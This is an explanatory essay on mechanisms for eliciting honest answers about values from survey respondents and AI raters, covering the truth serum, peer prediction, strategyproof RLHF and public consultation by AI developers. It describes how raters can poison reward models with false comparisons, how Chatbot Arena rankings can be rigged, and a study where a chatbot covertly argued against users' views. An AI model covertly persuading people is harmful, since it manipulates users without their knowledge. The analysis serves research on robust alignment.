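In 2004 the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to manage without knowing people's background beliefs, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives the score

log(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ x_j · log(y_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of people who chose answer j, and y_j is the share she predicted. The sum covers all possible answers. The term ȳ_k is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for answer k, so its logarithm is the average of their logarithms. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

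The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and it works like the logarithmic scoring rule, so people do best by predicting what they really expect.

Suppose a company asks whether its chatbot should refuse questions about drug doses. Everyone predicts that 30% will say yes, but 40% do. With natural logarithms, the first term is log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, for people who said yes and log(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, for people who said no. "Yes" earns more although it is the minority answer. Everyone made the same wrong prediction, so with α at 1 everyone also loses 0.02.

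This gives people a reason to be honest because a person's own value is evidence about other people's values. Someone who favours refusal knows of at least one person who does, so she predicts more support for it than an opponent would. She also expects opponents' predictions to pull the average too low. Opponents reason the same way about their own side, so both groups expect their own view to be more common than the average prediction.

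For example, suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 60% or 20% of people favour refusal, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who favours it will then think there is a three-quarters chance that the figure is 60%, and will predict that half of people will say yes. Someone who opposes it will think there is a one-third chance, and will predict 33%. If a large group answers honestly, the first term of the score is as follows:

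| Answer | Score if 60% favour refusal | Score if 20% do | Expected by someone who favours it | Expected by someone who opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to gain from honesty and lose from lying. The company didn't need to know the 60% and 20% figures, because people's predictions contained the information it needed.

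### What happens with values

The truth serum can reward honest answers about values only if people with different values expect different answers from others. After the trial, Ben favours refusal and Ana opposes it, but they agree about everything else, including how other people will answer. If both think there is a three-quarters chance that 60% of people favour refusal, both will expect a payoff of 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no". Both will therefore answer "yes", which is true for Ben but a lie for Ana. Raising the payments would give her a stronger reason to lie.

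The scheme also needs people to share background beliefs. A member of a small religious community may favour refusal for reasons she knows few outsiders share, so her own view is little evidence of theirs. If she thinks there is only a one-third chance that 60% of people favour refusal, she will expect −0.28 from an honest "yes" and 0.05 from "no". People who know their values are unusual are therefore among the most likely to have a reason to hide them.

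People must care more about the payment than about what the company does with their answers. Miller and colleagues show that an organiser can outweigh an outside interest by scaling up the payments. For either kind of person in the table, honesty is worth about 0.3 points more than lying, so payments of $10 a point would outweigh an interest worth up to about $3. But to set the payments, the company would have to guess how much people care about the decision, which is part of what it wants to find out.

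Even when all these conditions hold, honesty is best only if other people are honest. If everyone gave the opposite of their real answer and predicted accordingly, they would get the same scores as if they had all been honest, and nobody would gain by being the only honest person. People seem more likely to all give the respectable answer and predict that everyone else will too, in which case each of them would score zero. With α at 1, everyone's scores always add up to zero, so a group that answered honestly would do no better on average.

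The questions must also have a fixed list of answers and many respondents. To learn Ana's 0.75 and Ben's 0.96, the company would have to divide the scale into ranges and ask each person to choose one. Narrow ranges would require many more respondents, while wide ones would put people like Ana and Ben in the same range.

### Evidence from experiments

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and found the evidence that they improve answers "sparse and generally weak". Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business, partly because most are too complicated to explain to respondents.

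Most experiments on the truth serum tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without giving them the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. These experiments test whether people respond to the claim, and people might respond the same way if no formula existed. The claim also isn't strictly true, because honest answers earn the most only if other people are honest and share the same background beliefs.

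The claim seems to make people slightly more accurate. Two of the experiments in the review are especially relevant to values because they compare people's answers with real choices. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give away, and Barrage and Lee had students vote on whether to donate to public goods.

| Experiment | Choice was real | Choice was hypothetical | Hypothetical, but told that honesty pays |
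|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The claim removed most of the overstatement in the first experiment and less than half in the second. In Barrage and Lee's experiment, the claim affected only women and inexperienced participants, and warning people about the bias worked just as well.

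Weaver and Prelec also tested the scores without telling people that honesty pays. They asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and showed them their scores as they went along. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names over time. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence for the truth serum itself. But recognising a name is simpler than judging how cautious a chatbot should be. In another experiment, telling people that honesty pays changed their answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

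Peer prediction can also make people less honest. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple version of it repeatedly and showed them what each combination of answers would pay. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann notes that this game was unusually easy to exploit, and that honest answers took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

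When answers do take effort, payments based on other people's answers may help. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the real one. Participants could draw a marble from the real box if they first did an extra, unpaid task. People betting on other people's answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people betting on the right answer. More information made guesses more accurate.

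### Choice matching

In 2019, Cvitanić and colleagues designed choice matching, a more intuitive method related to the truth serum. It pairs an uncheckable question with a checkable one. Each person earns a score for her answer to the checkable question, plus a share of the average score of everyone who gave the same answer as she did to the uncheckable one.

Suppose a company asks people whether chatbots should refuse questions about drug doses, and how likely it is that a regulator will report a serious chatbot error in the next year. People who favour refusal say 60% on average, and people who oppose it say 20%. If everyone gives their group's average, a user who thinks the probability is 60% expects a Brier loss of 0.24 from the first group and 0.40 from the second. She would rather share the first group's scores, so she does best to say that she favours refusal.

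She will do this whether or not she favours it. If she shares Ana's values but expects serious errors, choice matching rewards her for joining the wrong group. The company needs a second question on which people's forecasts closely follow their values, but it can't check whether they do without already knowing those values.

Zawojska and Krawczyk tried choice matching in Warsaw, where they asked residents what they would pay for new solar panels. As the second question, they had residents divide 1,000 zloty between planting trees and other uses. Each person's choice, and the choices of people who gave similar answers about the panels, determined how much went to the trees. The method assumes that people who value solar panels more also value planting trees more, but only 54% of participants believed this, and 25% believed the opposite. Participants under choice matching said they would pay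 more for the panels than people who answered without an incentive. Nobody knows which amounts were closer to what people would really pay, because the panels were hypothetical.

### Rankings and comparisons

Raters who help train language models often compare or rank responses. Several recent payment schemes are meant to reward them for doing so honestly, and their designers have proved more about some schemes than about others.

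Under most peer prediction schemes, a rater gets her highest average score by being honest. But an employer may pay a bonus only to raters whose scores pass some threshold, and a lie that lowers a rater's average score can still raise her chance of passing it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives her the best chance of passing any threshold, provided that other raters are honest.

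Their new mechanism, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. Suppose a rater answers 100 yes/no questions and the organiser has decided that 50 answers will count as "yes". If she says yes 60 times, the organiser changes ten randomly chosen "yes" answers to "no" before comparing her answers with another rater's. She therefore can't gain by saying yes to everything, even when "yes" is the more common answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the stronger form of honesty for yes/no questions, as long as one rater's "yes" makes the other's more likely. With more than two possible answers, honesty still gives the highest average score, but the stronger guarantee can fail.

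In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) study a scheme in which a rater ranks several responses and earns more for every pair she puts in the same order as another rater drawn at random. They prove that ranking honestly gives her the best chance of reaching any given level of pay if the other raters are honest and everyone sees a noisy version of the same true order. The result still holds if some raters see that order less clearly than others.

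This may be roughly true when raters judge which of several medical answers is more accurate, but it is false when they disagree about what makes a response good. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, and a rater in the remaining 30% knows this. Her chance of agreeing with the other rater on that pair is 30% if she answers honestly and 70% if she lies. Enforced agreement has the same weakness when two raters have opposite values, because one rater's "yes" then makes the other's less likely.

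In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a scheme called acyclic peer agreement for raters who compare pairs of responses. They define three properties that a good scheme should have, covering both honesty and effort, but only "hope to prove" that theirs has them.

### Forecasting a considered judgement

A company could also create an outcome to score people against. For example, it could choose 200 citizens at random, give them a weekend of briefings and discussion, and then ask them whether its chatbot should refuse questions about drug doses. Before the weekend, it could ask thousands of users to forecast the share who will say yes, and score their forecasts with the Brier rule, which rewards honest forecasting.

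The company wouldn't need a panel for every question. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still works if there is only some chance that the organiser will check the answer. With 100 questions, the company could convene panels on five chosen at random. It would have to make the payments 20 times larger to give users the same incentive on each question.

Deliberation may help with the other two problems of value surveys, lack of effort and lack of a settled view. Panel members have time to think about both overdoses and patients who can't reach a doctor, so their answers may depend less on which one the question mentions. Moral graph elicitation has a similar aim, but participants say directly which values they find wiser.

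However, like forecasts of a national survey, these forecasts wouldn't reveal the users' own values. The values come entirely from the 200 panel members. Their answers would be better informed than the thousands they replace, but the company couldn't check them either. Nothing rewards the members for answering honestly, and they may vote with the group to avoid an argument or take an extreme position to influence the company.

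If the company instead asks Ana to forecast her own later judgement, her values matter again, but she can make the forecast come true. Suppose she thinks she has a 70% chance of favouring refusal after a month of reading. If the company pays her a dollar minus the Brier loss, an honest forecast earns her 79 cents on average. But if she forecasts 100% and then says "refuse" whatever she then thinks, she gets the full dollar. A larger payment would give her a stronger reason to do this.

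The company could avoid this problem by paying people only for forecasts about others and keeping the forecasts secret from the panel. But forecasters could still profit by influencing the panel. Companies and campaigners would also have their own reasons to try to influence it.

AI systems have made persuasion easier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation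 in which the chatbot argued openly.

These results suggest that the briefings are a greater danger than panel members' everyday use of chatbots, because a weekend spent questioning an AI system about the policy is much more like the open conversation than the covert one. The organisers could supply chatbots that argue for each side, but the verdict might then depend on which chatbot argued better. A large change of opinion doesn't show that anything went wrong, because good arguments also change people's minds. To tell persuasion from reflection, the company would need another way to know what the panel members value.

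### When no panel will ever meet

Some schemes need no final verdict. In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed one called reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can ever settle. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. Forecasters who expect the other group's median to be close to the truth do best by looking for the truth themselves.

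Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who worked on ten forecasting tasks. They told some participants to predict the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. These participants were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy, and not significantly less accurate than people whose pay depended on the truth. But as Lehmann points out, the superforecasters' own pay depended on the truth, so the experiment didn't test two groups that had only each other's forecasts to go on.

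In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' estimates were similar, but this doesn't show that they were right. If two groups predicted what the public would think about chatbots after deliberation, they might agree because both understood the public well, or because both had read the same newspapers.

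A self-resolving market works in a similar way, but people take part one at a time. In the version by Srinivasan and colleagues, each trader sees the current price and can buy or sell, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each trade. Shares are then worth the closing price, so traders try to predict where later traders will move it. Honesty is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a trader can gain at most a little by being dishonest if everyone else is honest.

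Ahlstrom-Vij used play money to compare a market of this general kind with an ordinary prediction market. Participants saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The two markets were equally accurate, but few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may not have noticed the difference between the markets. Slamka and colleagues tested three designs on 78 people and found all of them slightly less accurate than an ordinary market. On yes/no questions, none of the three did better than chance.

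These experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the price was close to the truth. If people bet on what the public would value after deliberation, a price of 70 cents might reflect what traders know about the public, or only what they expect later traders to pay.

### Measuring value in the brain

Ana and Ben could still face the same menu of rewards if they were scored against other people's answers or their own later judgements. A physical signal of what each of them wants would rule this out. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tried to build a payment scheme on brain scans.

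Suppose a brain scan can show whether someone places a high or a low value on something, and it is right 60% of the time. The organiser fines people $10 if their report disagrees with the scan. An honest person expects to pay $4 and a liar expects to pay $6, so lying costs an extra $2. If the scan were right only 51% of the time, lying would cost an extra 20 cents. Even a poor signal can therefore keep people honest if the fines are large enough. Pupil size could also serve as the signal, and it is cheaper to measure than brain activity.

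In each of 50 rounds, the researchers placed a participant in a group of 5 to 25 people who were deciding whether to buy a public good. While she was in the scanner, they showed her what the good was worth to her, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. She then reported whether her value was low or high. The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost of $5 per person. Each member's tax depended on her report and what the software inferred from her scan, and was higher if the two disagreed.

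Participants with low values reported them honestly about 96% of the time, and those with high values more than 99% of the time. The scheme achieved 93% of the benefit that a fully informed government could have produced. Krajbich and colleagues calculate that without scans, the best scheme would achieve 23% if it had to cover its costs, make honesty the best strategy and leave nobody expecting a loss. They didn't test that scheme on a second group, so some of the difference may come from people being more honest than the theory assumes.

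The main experiment had only ten participants. The software identified their values correctly 56% of the time, with a standard error of four points, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance. Participants with high values had a financial reason to be honest only if they thought the accuracy was above 55%. The researchers had told them it had been 60% in an earlier test, and they later guessed it was 64%. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't tell whether the scanner was catching lies. Lehmann compares the intimidation method with an old psychology technique in which researchers tell people they are connected to a lie detector, and part of the scanner's effect may have worked the same way.

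In a Caltech press release, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of people to decide whether a new highway is worth building, instead of holding a vote. This would be much harder for views about AI. The researchers had assigned the values in their experiment, so they knew the right answer for every scan and could use it to train and test their software. The scans may also have detected little more than whether someone saw a small number or a large one. To train software to recognise how much someone values caution, researchers would need scans of people whose values they already knew. If they used survey answers instead, the software would learn to predict survey answers, including dishonest ones.

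## What reason do raters have to lie when their answers train an AI system?

RLHF trains a chatbot using people's comparisons of its responses. Some of these raters are hired workers with no stake in how the finished model behaves. They gain little by hiding their views, but they may save effort by not forming any. Others are users, campaigners or members of the public who care how the model behaves, and they may exaggerate to pull the model toward their own views. The two problems need different remedies, because paying people to take more care does not stop them from exaggerating.

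### Hired raters

Raters paid for each comparison earn the most per hour by clicking quickly. They may also lie about themselves to get the job. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions, such as those about their background or experience, to get better-paid tasks. A developer who wants raters from many backgrounds may therefore get fewer backgrounds than it thinks.

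Many raters may have no firm preference to lie about. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted a growing share of the labels used to train small reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half, but the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed. Careless rating may therefore do limited damage at first, but developers may not notice when the damage grows.

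Developers can detect carelessness by repeating some comparisons, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or discourage it by paying more to raters who agree with others. Neither method does much to stop raters who want to change how the model behaves. They may care more about that than about a bonus of a few dollars, and a rater who always picks the stricter response will pass any consistency test.

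### Comparisons as votes

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, here the share of comparisons each response wins.

Carla's trick from the panel vote therefore works here too. Suppose Paul, Maria and Carla each compare every pair of the four responses to questions about drug doses. If all three are honest, "refuse" wins eight of its nine comparisons and "refer" wins seven. If Carla falsely says she prefers both "warn" and "answer" to "refuse", "refuse" wins only six. The reward model then gives "refer" the highest score, which is what she wanted.

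Even honest comparisons may not show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The developer trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few a great deal. A low-income student can say she prefers information about the grant to everything else, but not by how much. To give it more weight, she would have to misreport how she ranks the other responses.

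The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as choosing a response that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Such rules can make lying harder, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that they can't rule it out.

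### How one rater can ruin the result

A developer could instead keep each rater's answers separate, estimate what each one wants, and choose the model that gives them the highest average reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if raters lie under this approach.

In the model, k raters each compare n pairs of responses. Each response has features, such as accuracy or length, and each rater gives every feature a weight. Her reward from a response is the weighted sum of its features. The larger the difference in reward between two responses, the more reliably she picks the better one. She picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 10. She can therefore exaggerate a weight by choosing more consistently than she would if she were honest.

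Suppose 11 raters judge two responses. Ten of them care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand and gives them a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The software allows weights of up to 10.

| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points | True total reward | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
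| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, the developer chooses response A. But if the eleventh rater answers as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 10, response B appears better. Her reward rises from 0 to 0.01, while the others lose everything they wanted. Exaggerating her real interest would not have worked, because even a weight of 10 on brand mentions would have added only 0.1 to response B's score.

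Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single liar can destroy almost all the benefit in this way, however many raters there are. But in their construction, the liar can claim a weight as large as all the honest raters' weights combined. If the software capped weights at 2, the lie in this example would fail.

### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if a training method never lets a rater gain by lying, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is at most 1%.

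The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater who gives a weight of 1 to her favourite, slightly less than 1 to her second choice and almost 0 to the rest. If the training method is strategyproof, so is a voting rule that elects whichever response the trained model gives. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either follow one particular voter or let only two options win.

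Suppose the method always follows the first rater. Her favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and her second choice everyone else's favourite. The model then gives a response with a total reward of about 1, although another would have given almost k. A method that considers only two responses can do even worse, because both may be almost worthless to everybody. For methods that use chance, the paper gives each rater a different favourite and all of them the same second choice, much like the compromise that 1,000 voters shared in the earlier example.

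The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary data. If 100 raters had the same favourite, a method that followed any one of them would lose nothing. The theorem also doesn't show how often raters lie under existing methods, or how much harm their lies do.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated people's preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They then calculated how well random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule, would serve those preferences. In theory, this rule can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but it lost only a limited share in the four datasets. The researchers assumed that the recorded choices were honest, so their results estimate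 how much benefit a strategyproof rule loses, but not how much harm lying does.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a less drastic rule, which settles each choice between two responses by a separate vote. Raters can say which response they prefer but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate. The rule is strategyproof if what a rater wants in one case doesn't depend on what the model does in the others.

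Standard RLHF comes close to this rule if raters always pick the response they prefer and the model later has to choose between the same pairs of responses. Carla would then have a reason to be honest about "refuse" and "warn", because the model might have to choose between just those two. But a chatbot usually has many possible responses to each question, so a false comparison can help a rater's favourite without the model giving the response she pretended to like.

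### Taking the median of raters' weights

In the method Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the developer estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. The developer then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. In the example with 11 raters, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for bullet points, so the lie has no effect and response A wins.

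The method works only if the developer can set each feature independently. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. A rater who wants more of a feature already gives it a positive weight when she answers honestly, so she can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating.

But a chatbot's features often conflict. Suppose three raters must choose between a cautious response and a detailed one, and no response can be both.

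| | Weight on caution | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 1 |
| Second rater | 1 | 4 |
| Third rater | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The medians favour the detailed response. But if the first rater claims a weight of 5 on caution, the median for caution rises to 4, and she gets the cautious response she prefers.

Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof. It would be exactly strategyproof if raters could state their weights directly, but the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy comparisons. An estimation error can push a median from one side of zero to the other, so a rater may sometimes gain by shifting her answers to counteract it. The upper bound on her gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The comparisons must also cover the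 whole range of models that the developer might choose. Otherwise, a liar could push the result far from the best model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the highest possible average reward. But their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of raters grows, and the two can stay far apart if a minority cares much more than everyone else. If 20 raters give caution a weight of 10 and 80 give it a weight of −1, the average is 1.2 but the median is −1. The method would make the chatbot as incautious as possible, although more caution would give the raters a higher total reward. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

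### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can depend on how much people care. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible response. The company maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much.

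Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, a hospital might value its favourite response at 1 and its least favourite at 0.4. Reporting 0 instead of 0.4 makes the trained model less likely to give the hospital's least favourite response. Sun and colleagues prevent this with a version of the VCG scheme, in which each group pays the company for the loss its report causes the other groups. If the hospital exaggerated, its payment would rise by at least as much as it gained.

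This could work for organisations that already share the cost of a model, but it is awkward for public values. Developers normally pay people for their ratings, but under this scheme citizens would have to pay for their ratings to have influence. People who wanted something most others opposed would pay the most if they got their way. Someone who couldn't afford the charge would have to understate how much she cared.

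### Giving more weight to accurate raters

Hao and Duan's method rewards honest raters with influence instead of money. A navigation app might ask drivers which of two descriptions of the traffic is correct, and use their answers to train a language model. The app later checks the answers against road sensor data and gives accurate drivers more weight in future. Drivers who want influence therefore do best to report what they believe.

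Hao and Duan measure how far the method falls short of always following the most accurate driver. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They prove that the median doesn't achieve this, because it never gives the most accurate driver full weight.

Like a scoring rule, the method works only where someone can later check the answer, and no measurement can show how cautious a chatbot should be. A developer could still use the method for questions of fact, such as whether a medical answer gives the right dose.

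### Do people rate strategically?

The best evidence that people change their behaviour to influence AI comes from experiments. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of money in the ultimatum game. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI system to propose splits. Across five experiments, these participants changed their choices in ways that would teach the AI system to propose fair splits, even when they could not benefit from the training. They continued to do so in a later session, although the researchers had told them those choices would not train anything.

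This behaviour may not have been calculated. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants tended to reject unfair offers, even though they could have earned more by accepting them. The researchers took this as a sign of intuition rather than planning. They hadn't asked participants about their motives in the earlier experiments. Kool said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

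These participants may not have been dishonest. Someone who rejects an unfair split to teach an AI system fairness is expressing a view about how the system should behave. But a developer would be wrong to treat her choice as evidence of what she would do if no system were learning from her. The same applies to the listeners in the experiment by Cen and colleagues who used the like button more because they thought the music player was tracking it.

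Researchers have also tested whether people could manipulate Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from anonymous AI models and their votes determine a public ranking. Someone who wanted to promote one model could try to recognise its responses and always vote for them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* points out that this is slow, because the site has more than 190 models and any given model appears in only about 1% of new comparisons. But each vote affects the whole ranking, so a manipulator can also promote the model by voting in comparisons between other models. In tests based on past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's position.

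These tests show that manipulation is possible, not that anyone has done it. They also concern a ranking, which companies have commercial reasons to manipulate, rather than the ratings that train a model. There is little evidence of organised attempts to change a chatbot's values through dishonest ratings. Such a campaign would be hard to detect from the ratings alone, because someone who always pretends to prefer the stricter response gives the same answers as someone who really does prefer it.

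## How do AI developers gather the public's values now?

A few AI developers have asked samples of the public directly how their models should behave. They used plain questions, votes and rankings, and none of them describes a payment that depended on honesty. This matters more if participants had more to gain by answering insincerely, which depends on how the developer combined and used their answers.

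### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. A language model uses the principles to compare responses, which replaces some of the comparisons by human raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the test.

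A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They told participants that the results would train a chatbot. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how the chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements.

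Software sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agreed, the score was 0.38. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72.

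*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because a small or scattered minority could not block a statement, but a minority large enough to form one of the two groups could do so even if most people liked the statement.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. They had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

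An insincere participant could have had some influence on borderline statements. Suppose 70 people in each group voted on a statement and 60 in each agreed. Its score would be about 0.735, enough for it to be included. If one person who agreed had voted "disagree" instead, the score would have fallen to 0.722 and the statement would have missed the cut-off. Only 95 ideas could be included, so a participant might vote against a statement she mildly liked to make room for one she liked more.

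She could also have given her vote more weight by voting like the smaller group on other statements, so that the software placed her in that group. Her vote moves a group's share by five percentage points if 20 of its members vote on a statement, but by less than one point if 120 do. To use either trick well, she would have had to guess how others would vote and where the cut-off would fall, and nobody knew the cut-off until voting ended.

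### What Anthropic did next

The exercise had little visible effect on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic said the public's answers had informed one new principle, on being accessible to people with disabilities. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic announced a much longer document that explains why it wants Claude to have certain values. According to the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it.

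Anthropic has since consulted people in other ways. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reported what Claude users hoped for and feared from AI. The *Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds that these users came from 159 countries. In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these meetings "might inform" the constitution.

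A meeting about how people form good character led researchers to test a tool that gave Claude a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved less often on several internal tests when it had the tool, but the researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

Interviews and meetings have no formula for a participant to exploit, so someone who exaggerates her fears can't predict how that will affect the result. But outsiders also can't tell how the honest answers affected it. The 2023 scores are easier to check because the researchers published the votes, so anyone can recalculate them.

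### OpenAI's study of its Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that OpenAI ran after pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The study also involved about 1,000 people, who lived in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

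Each participant saw five to 20 invented requests on subjects where people disagree about the right response. They ranked four responses to each request, explained their choices, and rated and wrote criteria for a good response. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

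The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because some of it may come from the reasoning model's earlier training on human preference data. OpenAI says this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher picked up subtler points, inferring, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this point.

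OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. Reviewers considered risks that participants judging one request at a time might not have thought of, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In a later account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

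The search for proposals focused on the largest gaps between participants and the Spec. Someone who wanted to change a rule would therefore have done best to make the gap look as wide as possible by ranking last the response that the Spec seemed to favour, as Carla did with "refuse". She might also have written an explanation more heated than her real view. But OpenAI's reviewers could reject any resulting proposal, so she could at most have made them more likely to consider it.

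### Ratings from −10 to 10

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that uses the criteria from the same study. They wanted to know which values lay behind people's preferences, since a ranking doesn't show why someone prefers a response.

After ranking the four responses to a request, each participant saw six criteria and rated them from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant a response should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant entries, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

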